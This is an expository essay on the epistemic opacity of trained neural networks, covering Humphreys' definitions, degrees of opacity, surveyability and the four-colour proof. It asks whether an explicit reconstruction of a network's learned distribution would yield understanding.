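# Epistemic opacity of machine learning models: why reconstructing a model does not guarantee that anyone understands it

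## Trained models, the distributions they learn, and the question

In the philosophy of science, a process is epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that matter for judging and explaining its results. Paul Humphreys framed this definition for computer simulations. As *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) recounts, the problem extends to machine learning, particularly to deep neural networks, the programs behind most current image recognition, machine translation and chatbots.

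Engineers can inspect every number inside the neural networks they build, but they often cannot explain why a given input leads to a given output. One remedy is to extract an explicit model of what the network computes, in a form that a person can read, such as a table of probabilities or an equation. If the extraction succeeds, whether anyone then understands the network depends on what a network contains after training and on what "understanding the model" means.

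### How training fixes a network's parameters

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the previous layer, applies a simple non-linear function to it, and passes the result on. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, which are the numbers learned in training. Networks typically have millions of weights, and the largest have trillions, according to *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024).

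Training needs data and a loss, which is a formula that scores how badly the network's outputs fit the data. The procedure starts from some initial parameter values and repeats one step. It draws a small random batch of examples, computes the loss on that batch, works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly (the gradient), and shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, with θ for the parameters, L for the loss on the batch and η for the size of the step:

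θ(new) = θ(old) − η × gradient of L at θ(old)

Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, adds that training is not guaranteed to reach the lowest point of a large network's loss, because the loss has a complicated shape. Different parameter values can also define exactly the same function. For example, renumbering the units in a hidden layer and moving their weights with them changes the stored list of numbers without changing any output. Training therefore finds one satisfactory setting of the parameters, and it would be a mistake to look for the true one.

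The training procedure is not mysterious. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), which concerns the use of AI in mathematics, points out that students in a first machine learning class often have to program the gradient computation themselves. The trained model is opaque because it has an enormous number of parameters, which interact non-linearly and were set by a partly random process of error correction.

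### Joint, marginal and conditional distributions

Reading the finished product as a probability distribution takes a little vocabulary. Suppose someone notes on many mornings whether it rained overnight and whether the pavement is wet, and finds these long-run proportions:

| | Pavement wet | Pavement dry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| No rain | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.34 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

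The four inner numbers are the joint distribution of the two variables, with one probability for each combination of values. The totals at the edges are the marginals. Adding up each row gives the marginal for rain (0.30 and 0.70) and discards the information about the pavement. A conditional distribution gives the probabilities of one variable when the value of the other is known. After rain, the pavement is wet with probability 0.27 / 0.30 = 0.90, and after a dry night with probability 0.07 / 0.70 = 0.10.

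The joint distribution determines all the other numbers, but the conditional distribution of wetness given rain does not, since someone who knows only the 0.90 and the 0.10 can't tell how often it rains. Adding the marginal for rain is enough to recover the joint distribution, because a joint probability is a marginal times a conditional. This is called the chain rule. It gives 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27 for one cell, and the other cells are calculated the same way.

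A state describes a system at one moment in enough detail that knowing its past would not improve predictions of its future. A hidden variable affects the data but does not appear in them, like the street-cleaning truck that may explain the wet pavements on dry mornings.

### From a loss to a distribution

Now take a model with a single parameter, q, which is its predicted probability of a wet pavement after rain. A standard loss charges the model minus the logarithm of the probability that it gave to what actually happened, so that confident errors are expensive. Averaged over the rainy mornings in the table, the loss is

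−0.90 ln q − 0.10 ln(1 − q)

This comes to 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.47 at q = 0.99. The minimum, about 0.33, is at exactly q = 0.90. Lowering the loss is enough for the model to learn the frequency 0.90 without anyone entering it.

A network that sorts images or predicts words does the same with far richer inputs. Its last layer outputs a score z, which can be any real number, for each possible answer. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For every input x, the network therefore gives a probability for each answer y, and these probabilities form the conditional distribution p(y|x). Training the network with the logarithmic loss amounts to maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable.

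How much of the conditional distribution p(y|x) a model learns depends on the loss. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) lists what an ideal predictor would return under common losses. It would return the mean of y given x under squared error, the median under absolute error, and the most probable class under a loss that only counts right and wrong answers. Of the losses the paper lists, only the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has the same optimum as the logarithmic loss, yields the whole of p(y|x). In the paper's running example, an imaginary researcher predicts the mathematics grades of Portuguese school students. A linear formula based only on the grade in Portuguese has a mean squared error of 16.0 on test data, while a three-layer network that uses all the recorded attributes has an error of 8.9. The network approximates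 the average grade of students with given attributes and contains no information about how widely their grades vary.

The scatter can come from an assumption. If grades vary around the network's prediction f(x) in a bell curve of fixed width σ, then −ln p(y|x) equals (y − f(x))² / 2σ² plus a constant, so minimising squared error is the same as maximising likelihood. According to lecture notes from the University of Cambridge, the two procedures coincide in general, at least for simple distributions. But because a person chose the shape of the distribution here and the network determined only its centre, a claim to have extracted "the distribution the network learned" would be partly a claim about that person's assumption.

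Generative models, the ones that produce text or images, aim at the distribution of the data themselves, p(x). A language model gets there through the chain rule. It outputs a conditional distribution for the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, and the product of these conditionals along a passage is the probability of the passage:

p(w₁, …, w_T) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

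A language model's probability for a text is the product of the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it, as in 0.30 × 0.90 but with more factors. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of a hundred tokens, so nobody could list the joint distribution, but anyone with the parameters can compute the probability of any one text. The state here is the window of recent tokens that the model can take as input. The window and the parameters together determine the distribution of the next token.

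Other generators give less access to the distribution they have learned. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on image generation, distinguishes models that specify p(x) explicitly, at least approximately, from models that specify it only through a sampling procedure. A generative adversarial network is of the second kind. It turns random noise into images, and there may be no usable formula for the probability of a given image. A variational autoencoder has a formula, but it sums over all values of the hidden variables, which is infeasible to compute for realistic networks. "The distribution a network has learned" can therefore be one whose probabilities we can compute exactly for each case, or one from which we can only draw samples.

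The learned distribution is also easy to confuse with two others. Aboulalaâ complains that accounts written for machine learning readers often use one symbol for the unknown law of the language, the distribution of texts in the training corpus and the learned distribution, which the model's parameters define. The corpus distribution gives probability zero to every text outside the corpus, so it could never produce a new one. The learned distribution gives some probability to unseen texts because the network forms similar internal representations of similar contexts. It generally differs from the unknown law, which the network may be unable to express under any setting of its parameters.

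Further training changes the distribution a model has learned. When developers tune a chatbot on human ratings, ideally the tuning multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here r is the response's reward, and β controls how far the tuning may depart from the original distribution. Settings used when generating output can change the distribution again. For example, a low "temperature" favours the likelier tokens. Anyone who wants to study the fitted distribution has to sample from it without these adjustments.

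### Target system, trained system and reconstruction

Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* discusses a weather example that helps distinguish the things people call "the model". In 2021, Weyn and colleagues trained networks to predict four variables, including the temperature two metres above the ground, on a grid covering the globe. The inputs were earlier values of the same variables and some information on topography and sunlight. An ensemble of 32 such networks nearly matched a leading conventional forecasting model, although its makers had built almost no meteorology into it.

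The target system here is the atmosphere, the part of the world that the data come from. The trained system is the set of networks with their parameters fixed. Suppose someone analyzed one of the networks and extracted equations that gave the same forecasts. Those equations would be a reconstruction, which is an explicit model, extracted from a trained system, that is meant to describe what the system computes. They could describe the network perfectly and still be wrong about the atmosphere, for instance if the network relied on a pattern that held in the years of the training data and later disappeared.

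The target system of a language model is easy to misidentify. The data are texts, so the target is people's writing, and only indirectly what the texts are about. Aboulalaâ stresses that a next-token probability of 0.7 estimates how often the token follows, not how confident one should be in a proposition. A false sentence that people often write can get a high probability. An exact account of such a distribution would primarily describe how people write, as modified by any tuning by the developers.

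"Understanding the model" can therefore mean understanding how the trained system gets from inputs to outputs, or understanding the target system by way of the trained one. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, calls these the model-directed and world-directed ways of interpreting a network, and observes that the first aim "slips quietly" into the second. One of Duede's cases is a network that predicts the formation enthalpy of materials, the heat released or absorbed when a compound forms from its elements. Its developers reported that the first layer grouped the elements by their place in the periodic table, and concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of the domain. Duede replies that they assumed, rather than showed, that activity inside the network represents anything in chemistry. The reply seems slightly too strong, since a grouping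 that matches the periodic table is some evidence of a connection. But getting from the pattern in the network to a fact about materials requires a separate argument, which the developers did not give.

Freiesleben and colleagues make a similar distinction based on why someone studies a trained system. An auditor looks for faults, sceptically checking the system against known answers or legal and ethical standards. A scientist who hopes to learn about the world from the system has to trust it, at least after enough auditing. The auditor may also care how a grade-predicting network treats a combination of attributes that no student has, which is noise to the scientist.

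Philosophers disagree about how much understanding a phenomenon depends on understanding the network used to study it. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, holds that scientists can understand a phenomenon through a network without understanding its inner workings, provided they have good evidence linking the network to the phenomenon. Beisbart, more cautiously, holds that a network's prediction explains an event only if the network contains an explanation, and that users typically do not know whether it does. Reconstructing the network might give users the knowledge Beisbart thinks they lack, though on Sullivan's view it might be irrelevant to understanding the phenomenon.

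### The question

If someone handed us the exact distribution that a network has learned, written out explicitly, what would we then understand?

Scientists want to know because, as *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* notes, it is hard to find out from an opaque model why a result came out as it did, or what would have happened in other circumstances. People who check AI systems want to know because a test covers only the inputs somebody thought to try, and a readable account of the whole distribution would in principle cover the rest.

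A reader of the wet-pavement table can see that rain and wetness go together, and can work out any probability that involves the two. But the table does not show that rain wets pavements and that wet pavements do not bring rain, because the chain rule works in both directions (0.34 × 0.79 and 0.30 × 0.90 both give 0.27, up to rounding). It also leaves out the street-cleaning truck. So even though the four numbers are easy to take in and fully specify the joint distribution, they lack causal information that most people would count as part of understanding the pavement.

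With a large network, the reader may not get even that far. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) points out that we already have a complete description of a trained network in its weights and elementary operations, from which we can compute any internal quantity. Yet according to the paper, apart from pointing to those weights, "we cannot say how it classifies an image as a cat or a dog". Researchers have since recovered a good deal from trained networks, but the example still counts against the idea that a description only has to be complete and correct. An explicit distribution would be another complete description, this time of what the network does, in a language that statisticians already read. Perhaps that change of language is what was missing, or perhaps the distribution would also be too large to take in.

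## What epistemic opacity is

Whether an explicit distribution would make a trained network less opaque depends on what opacity is, and philosophers have not settled on one account. Most of them start from two definitions in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009), a reply to two critics who thought simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. Humphreys answered that simulations move people away from the centre of science, because nobody can examine every step between the model and the result.

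### Humphreys' two definitions

A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know all of the process's epistemically relevant elements at t. It is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X ever to know them all.

Both definitions treat a process as opaque to someone in particular. A simulation that is opaque to a new member of a research group in January may no longer be opaque to them in June. Essential opacity does not go away like this, because it depends on what X is capable of knowing. Humphreys held that most simulations are essentially opaque to humans because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce.

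The definitions also concern processes rather than systems, as *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* emphasises. A trained network involves at least two processes, the training that fixed its parameters and the computation that takes an input to an output. Someone could follow one without being able to follow the other.

### Which elements are relevant

The definitions are of little use until we know which elements of a process are "epistemically relevant". Humphreys says this depends on the kind of process and gives the example of mathematical proofs, where one reader may think a step is necessary to the justification and another may find it too trivial to write down.

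Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, thinks the phrase leads to a dilemma. We can divide a climate simulation coarsely, for instance into the model's states at successive times. These are clearly relevant, but scientists can know them, so the simulation is not opaque. Or we can divide it finely, into single additions and multiplications. Nobody can know all of those, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant, so again the simulation may not be opaque. Defining relevance by the agent's interests doesn't help, because a process would then stop being opaque to anyone who didn't care how it worked.

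In *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, Boge and Grünke count information about a process as relevant to someone interested in its output if it helps to justify accepting the output for its intended purpose, or if it gives insight into how the process leads from input to output. They take their idea of insight from the physicist Richard Feynman, who held that you understand an equation if you can tell what its solutions will be like without solving it. By their criterion, most individual lines of code are irrelevant, and presumably so are most individual weights.

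The criterion avoids the dilemma because the relevant information can be at any level of detail. It also explains why people disagree about the same network. A doctor with good test results for a diagnostic network may have all the justification the job requires but no insight. However, the second half of the criterion brings opacity very close to lack of understanding. If the relevant information is whatever gives insight, then it is nearly true by definition that anyone who knows all of it will understand the model.

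### Three levels and Laplace's demon

Boge and Grünke put the definitions into logical notation and add a third level. In words, the levels are:

- Ordinary opacity: for this agent, at this time, there is some relevant element that the agent does not know.
- Essential opacity: for this agent, at every time, there is some relevant element that the agent does not know.
- Fundamental opacity: for every agent, whatever its nature, and at every time, there is some relevant element that the agent does not know.

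Essential opacity means that at every moment a person must be missing some element of the process, though it need not be the same element each time. A limited memory is enough to cause this. Someone reading one parameter per second would need about 32 years to get through a billion of them, and would have forgotten nearly all of them by the end. They could look up any one parameter, but at every moment they would not know most of the others.

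One detail of Boge and Grünke's notation doesn't seem to match what they intend if we read it literally. They replace Humphreys's "impossible" with "at no time", so a process that X could easily have understood but never looked at would count as essentially opaque to X. The definition works only if "does not know" means something like "cannot find out".

Boge and Grünke separate essential from fundamental opacity using a weaker version of Laplace's demon, the intelligence imagined by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, for which nothing in the past or future would be uncertain. Their demon knows the starting conditions of an algorithm and computes vastly faster than any human. It could go through every step of a simulation or a training run, so the opacity of both is contingent on human limits. Only something that stayed opaque to the demon would be fundamentally opaque. Their candidate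 from physics is the exact velocity of a particle in Bohmian versions of quantum theory, which exists according to the theory but which no conceivable experiment could reveal. They suspect that model-opacity in machine learning, ignorance of the mechanism in the world that lets a trained system succeed, may also be fundamental.

The demon example shows that the information is available, but having it may not amount to understanding. Boge and Grünke concede in a footnote that the demon need not gain insight just by executing an algorithm, although they expect that the demon would have an excellent basis for gaining it.

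### How a written-down algorithm can be opaque

The rules for every step of a computer program are fixed in advance, and anyone with the code can look them up. Boge and Grünke, following the philosopher Johannes Lenhard, call this algorithmic transparency. Neural networks have it as much as simulations do. It rules out fundamental opacity, but it does little to help a person reading the code understand it.

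Simulations are opaque because they are complex. The software that simulates collisions for ATLAS, a large experiment at CERN's particle collider, has around a million lines of code, and perhaps a hundred million once compiled into machine instructions. Many people wrote parts of it, and it links models from several areas of physics. Some of these models are only curves fitted to data. Nobody can easily tell how changing one parameter will affect the rest. Still, physicists wrote each part for a reason, and they document the parts and test them separately and together. Boge and Grünke conclude that much of this opacity can be overcome in practice.

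They find a different source of opacity in machine learning, namely the learning method. A modeller who adjusts a simulation by hand can say why. A training run adjusts the parameters by itself, sometimes over tens of thousands of passes through the data, and the final values carry no record of the steps. Complexity plays a part here as well. One network for particle physics had five hidden layers of 300 units each, which makes 300⁵, or about 2.4 trillion, paths through its hidden layers. But a tiny network is enough to show that the two sources differ. The exclusive-or function returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and otherwise returns 0. A network with two hidden units can compute it as follows:

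h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The first hidden unit counts how many inputs are 1. The second is above zero only when both inputs are 1, and subtracting twice its value then brings the answer from 2 to 0. The network has nine parameters, and a reader can see why it works. If a training run had produced these parameters, nobody could tell from them what values the run started from or how each example changed them.

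Researchers can learn something about training in general. In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks on a yes-or-no task with 4,096 possible inputs and measured how much information each layer carried about the input and about the correct answer. Information about the answer rose first, and then, in a much longer second phase, the layers lost information about the input. Boge and Grünke consider this a real insight into the learning process, but not a general result about deep learning.

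### Which property of a network is to blame

Philosophers also call these two problems inference-opacity and training-opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why it gives the outputs it does, and training-opaque if they cannot say how the data led to its parameters. One way to investigate the causes in this literature is to add one typical property of deep networks to a small model that everyone finds transparent, and see whether the model becomes opaque. The usual starting points are a small decision tree (a set of nested if–else rules) and a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies probabilities estimated separately for each feature.

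Three common explanations for opacity are insufficient. Naive Bayes classifiers use continuous values and remain easy to read, so continuity is not enough to cause opacity. Non-linearity is not enough either. The rule "accept red cylinders and blue boxes, reject blue cylinders and red boxes" is non-linear (it is exclusive-or applied to colours and shapes), but it can be written in two lines of if–else. Hidden variables that nobody assigned a meaning to also seem harmless in small numbers, since people routinely handle compound quantities such as mass, the product of volume and density.

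Size, on the other hand, is sufficient for inference-opacity but not for training-opacity. No reader could follow a tree with a million nested rules, but each probability in an enormous naive Bayes model is still a frequency that someone could recount from the data. Training in small batches is sufficient for training-opacity unless the algorithm provably reaches the same result in any order, but it is not sufficient for inference-opacity. For example, a network with only two parameters is readable, even though their values may depend on the order in which thousands of examples arrived.

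The test finds properties that are enough by themselves to make a model opaque, so it can miss properties that contribute to opacity in combination. A reader can go through a million naive Bayes probabilities one at a time because each contributes separately. In a network, the effect of one weight depends on many others, which plausibly makes the network much harder to read than a naive Bayes model of the same size. In the test's defence, there seem to be no examples of small inference-opaque models. That would make size necessary as well as sufficient, but it doesn't show how much the interactions between weights add.

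### What a person might be missing

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what someone knows about a system. Functional (or algorithmic) transparency is knowing which algorithm the system carries out, meaning the rules it uses to turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowing how the code realises that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened when the system ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data involved.

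Someone can have one of these without the others. Climate models accumulate "kludges", local fixes that make the program work without a theoretical justification, and these obscure the overall algorithm even from people who have the code. Creel adds that machine learning involves two algorithms, the one that does the learning and the one that results from it. People who complain about black boxes usually mean the second.

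Andreas Kaminski, Michael Resch and Uwe Küster instead ask why the knowledge is missing. As Boge and Grünke summarise their work, the sources are social (scientists build on code that other people wrote), technological (they do not fully understand their hardware) and mathematical (the problem is difficult, and the code that solves it is opaque). Boge and Grünke reply that much of this is familiar from science without computers. Feynman, for example, admitted privately that he had never thoroughly understood the proofs Freeman Dyson used to justify Feynman's diagrams.

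Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) observe in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* that Kaminski and his co-authors leave out deliberate secrecy, and they extend the list to eight sources. One is lost knowledge, as with old business software written in COBOL, whose programmers are retiring. Another, which matters more for networks, is "foreign representation". A network may have learned the ordinary concept of a tree but spread it over many units, so that people need a translation. It may also respond to a pattern that means nothing to humans, who would then need a new concept to understand it.

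According to Ratti's *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), Humphreys later came to describe deep networks as representationally opaque, meaning that what they represent is distributed over many units and is implicit, so people have to infer it. Ratti accepts much of this diagnosis but not Humphreys' pessimism, because scientists keep meaningful control over other parts of a machine learning project.

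### Degrees of opacity

Humphreys' definition seems to make opacity a yes-or-no matter, although a footnote allows for partial opacity. In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, San Pedro argues that we should treat opacity as a matter of degree. An agent can know more about a process at a later time, two agents can know different amounts about it at the same time, and one process can be harder than another for the same agent to understand. On this view, an agent can reduce the opacity of an essentially opaque process, but only to a level that the agent's nature determines.

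San Pedro's example is a simple pendulum of length L, whose angle θ obeys

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. In San Pedro's treatment, a computer has to solve this equation numerically. For small swings, however, sin θ is close to θ, and the simplified equation has a solution that fits on one line, with θ₀ for the largest angle:

θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t)

A physicist's knowledge of when to simplify has turned an opaque process into a transparent one. San Pedro considers the objection that the opacity may only have shifted to the expert's judgement. The simplification is also accurate only for small angles. Replacing sin θ with θ overstates it by less than 0.2 per cent at 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), but by 57 per cent at 90 degrees. The transparent formula therefore describes only part of what the opaque simulation covered, and a simplified account of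 a network could easily have the same limitation.

### Opacity as difficulty of understanding

In the 2021 paper, Beisbart himself proposes that a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists who have just set it up and applied it would find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition drops the list of elements altogether. Part of the motivation is a thought experiment about a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every computation in a simulation. She may still not grasp which earlier values were the reason for a later one, or be able to say what would have happened if one step had gone wrong. Other philosophers have tied opacity to surveyability, which is whether a person can check the steps by hand. The thought experiment is meant to show that this account is also too narrow.

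Beisbart's main example is the British climate model HadCM3. One run predicted that sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists can know, in a thin sense, why the model gave this figure, because they know the initial state and the equations and have evidence that the program solves those equations well. Understanding why is harder, because they would have to infer how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently, or what change would have produced 0.32 metres.

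One objection is that scientists can run the simulation again with the clouds changed. Beisbart replies partly that this takes a lot of computing time, and partly that the general sense scientists gain from many runs is mostly qualitative. The first reply is weaker for trained networks, many of which return an output almost at once. Anyone with access can try thousands of altered inputs in an afternoon, yet people still call the networks opaque, apparently because they can't anticipate the outputs.

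Trained networks are also harder to understand because they typically have no level of description that a person wrote, whereas the thin explanation of the sea-level figure used equations that describe an atmosphere and an ocean. *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (Beisbart, 2026) collects complaints from scientists, for example that they struggle to predict a model's outcomes accurately, and treats them as symptoms. According to the chapter, opacity in Humphreys' sense applies to some forms of machine learning and causes some of the symptoms. Another partial cause is that researchers currently lack informative higher-level descriptions of the models.

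Beisbart concludes that we can use "opacity" either as an umbrella term for all the difficulties people have with these models or for one specific problem that does much to explain those difficulties. The narrower use seems better for judging reconstructions. If opacity is whatever stands in the way of understanding, removing it produces understanding by definition. If it means not knowing the relevant elements, we can ask whether someone who learns them also comes to understand the model, and the answer could be no.

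### Language models in 2026

Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, applies the term to language models in a slightly altered sense. "Humphreys opacity" here means that a responsible decision-maker cannot survey, in good time, the steps from a known input to a desirable output. The reference to time is debatable because, as Creel points out, even a simple calculation runs too fast to follow, yet we can understand it afterwards. But the time condition suits Schliesser's subject, organisations that have to act on the output.

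In Schliesser's account, neither users nor engineers can survey a language model's steps while it is running, and they may not always be able to afterwards. A running copy of the model has no insight into its own machinery either. As organisations add language models to their procedures, the models replace steps that people could previously check and make it harder to learn from failures. Aircraft carry flight recorders so that investigators can work backwards from a crash, but Schliesser knows of no equivalent for language models. The comparison is slightly off, because developers can in principle record every intermediate number in a run, but investigators would not know how to interpret the record.

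Readers of the post discussed whose ignorance makes a system opaque. One asked whether refrigerators and X-ray machines are also opaque, since he had no idea how they work. Schliesser replied that it depends on who the responsible agent is, and another reader noted that dairy experts can trace a spoiled batch of milk to its cause regardless of what the rest of us know. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran compared relying on language models with relying on human experts, and Schliesser agreed that the opacity is the same kind. Another reader found that the reasoning a model writes out before its answer often explained an odd result. Such text can help, but the same process generates it, so showing that it describes what produced the answer requires separate evidence.

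### What a reconstruction could remove

Suppose now that someone extracts a correct explicit model of what a trained network computes. The kinds of opacity fare differently:

| What people do not know | Could the reconstruction tell them? |
|---|---|
| The rules that turn inputs into outputs | Yes, if it is small enough to take in |
| What the hidden units represent | Only if it uses concepts that people have or can learn |
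| How the data led to the parameters | No |
| What happened in one run on particular hardware | No, but it could show that a run went wrong |
| What the developers keep secret | Partly |
| What in the world makes the predictions succeed | Not by itself |

The first row is the most promising, and its main obstacle is size. Researchers can sometimes delete 95% of a network's parameters with little loss of performance, but a network that began with a million would still have 50,000. A reconstruction must be far shorter than that for a person to read it, and shorter reconstructions tend to be less faithful to the network.

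A reconstruction also cannot show how a network was trained, for a simpler reason. A network's random starting values could, by an extremely unlikely coincidence, equal the final values of a trained network. The two networks would compute the same function and have the same reconstruction, although one had never been trained on any data. People therefore need records of the training to know a network's history.

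A reconstruction might help even where a network is essentially opaque to humans, at least on Boge and Grünke's criterion. People still wouldn't know the billion parameters, but the parameters would matter less because a shorter account would supply the insight. Someone would still have to justify the claim that the shorter account matches the network. That will usually take another large computation, which most readers will have to accept on trust.

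## Surveyability, or when a person can take in a whole model

Mathematicians already faced the problem of accepting a large computation on trust in the 1970s, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four color theorem and nobody could check the whole proof by hand. Philosophers discussed the case using Ludwig Wittgenstein's notion of surveyability. A proof is surveyable if a person can take in its parts and how they combine, and we can ask whether a trained network or a reconstruction is surveyable too.

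### From Wittgenstein to the four-colour theorem

In notes from the late 1930s and early 1940s, Wittgenstein wrote that a mathematical proof must be surveyable. One of his targets was the logical notation of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, which turns a sum of two large numbers into a formula with so many variables that the reader has to count them. Counting them already relies on the ordinary arithmetic the formula was supposed to support.

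In *Surveyability and Mathematical Certainty* (2017), Büttner takes the remark to mean that we can call something a "proof" only if people can agree, just by looking, whether the pattern on the page has the right structure, but doubts that we actually use the word this way. Floyd (2023), in *“Surveyability” in Hilbert, Wittgenstein and Turing*, connects surveyability with communication, since people can pass on and reproduce a surveyable proof with certainty. Wittgenstein also separated proofs from experiments. If a repeated experiment gives a different result, we may have learned something about the world, but if a repeated calculation does, someone has made a mistake. Secco and Pereira (2017) trace how this distinction entered the dispute about Appel and Haken's proof.

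The four colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered a smallest one. They showed that it would have to contain at least one of 1,834 arrangements of regions. They then used a computer to show that each arrangement is "reducible", which means that no smallest map needing five colours can contain it, so there are no such maps. The computer ran for over a month, and its part of the proof is too long for a person to work through. The ring of regions around an arrangement could have up to 14 members, and a ring of 14 has 199,291 possible colourings, even when those that differ only by swapping colour names are counted as one.

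Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. He called a proof surveyable if mathematicians can definitively check it by hand, and this one failed the test. On his account, our knowledge of the theorem rests on an argument like this:

1. The computer reported that all the arrangements are reducible.
2. Carefully written computer programs reliably output true claims.
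3. So all the arrangements are reducible, and the theorem follows.

The second premise is about the reliability of a piece of equipment, so pure reasoning can't establish it. Tymoczko concluded that we know the theorem only empirically, as we know the result of an experiment.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that mathematics had in some sense always been empirical, so nothing had changed. Paul Teller replied that Appel and Haken did survey all the arrangements, with a computer's help. He argued that surveying is how people find out whether they have a proof, and that a new way of surveying doesn't change what a proof is. Teller seems right about what "proof" means, but the computer's survey did not let anyone see why each arrangement is reducible.

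Tyler Burge disputed the second premise. Mathematicians often rely on memory, as when they recall proving a lemma (an intermediate result) that morning. They are entitled to trust what they seem to remember unless they have a reason for doubt, so they infer the theorem from the remembered reasoning without first testing their memory or using its reliability as a premise. Burge held that a computer that carries out Appel and Haken's own reasoning is a resource of the same kind. If so, their knowledge is a priori, meaning that its justification does not depend on observation, even though a hardware fault could overturn it.

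Burge and Tymoczko disagree about what sort of knowledge Appel and Haken had, but neither doubts that they had knowledge or requires anyone to have taken in the whole proof.

### Checking the steps and taking in the whole

Bassler's *The surveyability of mathematical proof* (2006) distinguishes local from global surveyability. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can survey its individual steps in some order, and globally surveyable if a person can comprehend it as a whole. Lamberov's *Three Types of Surveyability of Mathematical Proof* (2024) adds a "mesoscopic" level between the two, at which geometric intuition helps a reader grasp a group of elementary steps together.

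The local notion is ambiguous. A person could check any one colouring in the four-colour proof but not all of them, and even someone who checked them all might not see how they fit together.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied surveyability to computer simulations in 2018. They treat a simulation as an argument from a model's assumptions and starting conditions to its outcome, and call it opaque to a person who does not have access to, and cannot survey, all the steps of the justification. Beisbart credits their account with escaping the dilemma about which elements of a process are relevant, because nobody can check the whole computation by hand, however we divide it. But he thinks the account mostly restates a familiar engineering problem, which programmers handle by running the code on problems with known solutions. He gives the counterexample of Susan, who can check every step and still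 not understand the outcome.

Conway's Game of Life is an everyday version of Susan's situation. It is played on a grid of cells. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three, and all other cells die or stay dead. A child can apply these rules on squared paper, yet Beisbart points out that it is very hard to understand how such a simulation's outcomes arise.

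The particle-physics network with five hidden layers of 300 units makes the same point with numbers. Suppose that it has 20 inputs and one output. It then has

20 × 300 + 4 × 300 × 300 + 300 = 366,300

weights, and each prediction takes one multiplication per weight. Someone who did one multiplication every five seconds, eight hours a day, would finish a single prediction in about 64 working days. A patient person could therefore check a whole run. With one slip in every thousand multiplications they would also make about 366 mistakes, so the checker's reliability is at least as much of an issue as the computer's.

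The 2.4 trillion paths through the hidden layers, each passing through one unit per layer, make it difficult to explain how the network arrived at an output. An input can affect the output along any of these paths, and whether a path carries anything depends on which units are active. Going through them all at one path per second would take about 77,000 years, and a different input could activate different units. Computing the output doesn't require following each path, because each unit adds up everything that reaches it and passes on a single number.

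The problem is probably smaller than the path count suggests, because many paths may have almost no effect on the output and many others may duplicate one another. But someone has to find out which ones, and checking multiplications does not help with that.

### Simulatability and decomposability

Machine learning researchers have their own vocabulary for these differences, which largely comes from Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018). Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, set out three levels of transparency:

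- Simulatability: a person can work through the model themselves. The model has to be small as well as simple, because nobody can run a very large set of simple rules in their head.
- Decomposability: a person can break the model into its inputs, parameters and computations, and explain each one.
- Algorithmic transparency: a person can understand the procedure that produces the output. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier finds the stored example most similar to the new case and copies its label.

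A formula might predict house prices by adding up weighted features. Each weight has a plain meaning, which is how much the predicted price changes if that feature goes up by one unit and the others stay the same. The formula is both simulatable and decomposable with five features, but only decomposable with five thousand. A formula can also be simulatable but not decomposable. Anyone can calculate 3a − 2b, but the calculation explains little if nobody knows how to interpret the scores a and b.

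Belle and Papantonis compare common types of model on the three levels and mark all three "not applicable" for multi-layer neural networks. This is reasonable for the networks people use in practice but too strong as a general rule, because the exclusive-or network with two hidden units is simulatable and we can say what each unit does. Belle and Papantonis do allow that a network with no hidden layers could be simulatable.

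Simulatability is close to what Tymoczko meant by surveyability, since both require that a person can do the work by hand. Neither is enough for a person to understand the whole model. Someone who spends 64 days calculating one prediction has simulated the network but might still be unable to guess the next prediction.

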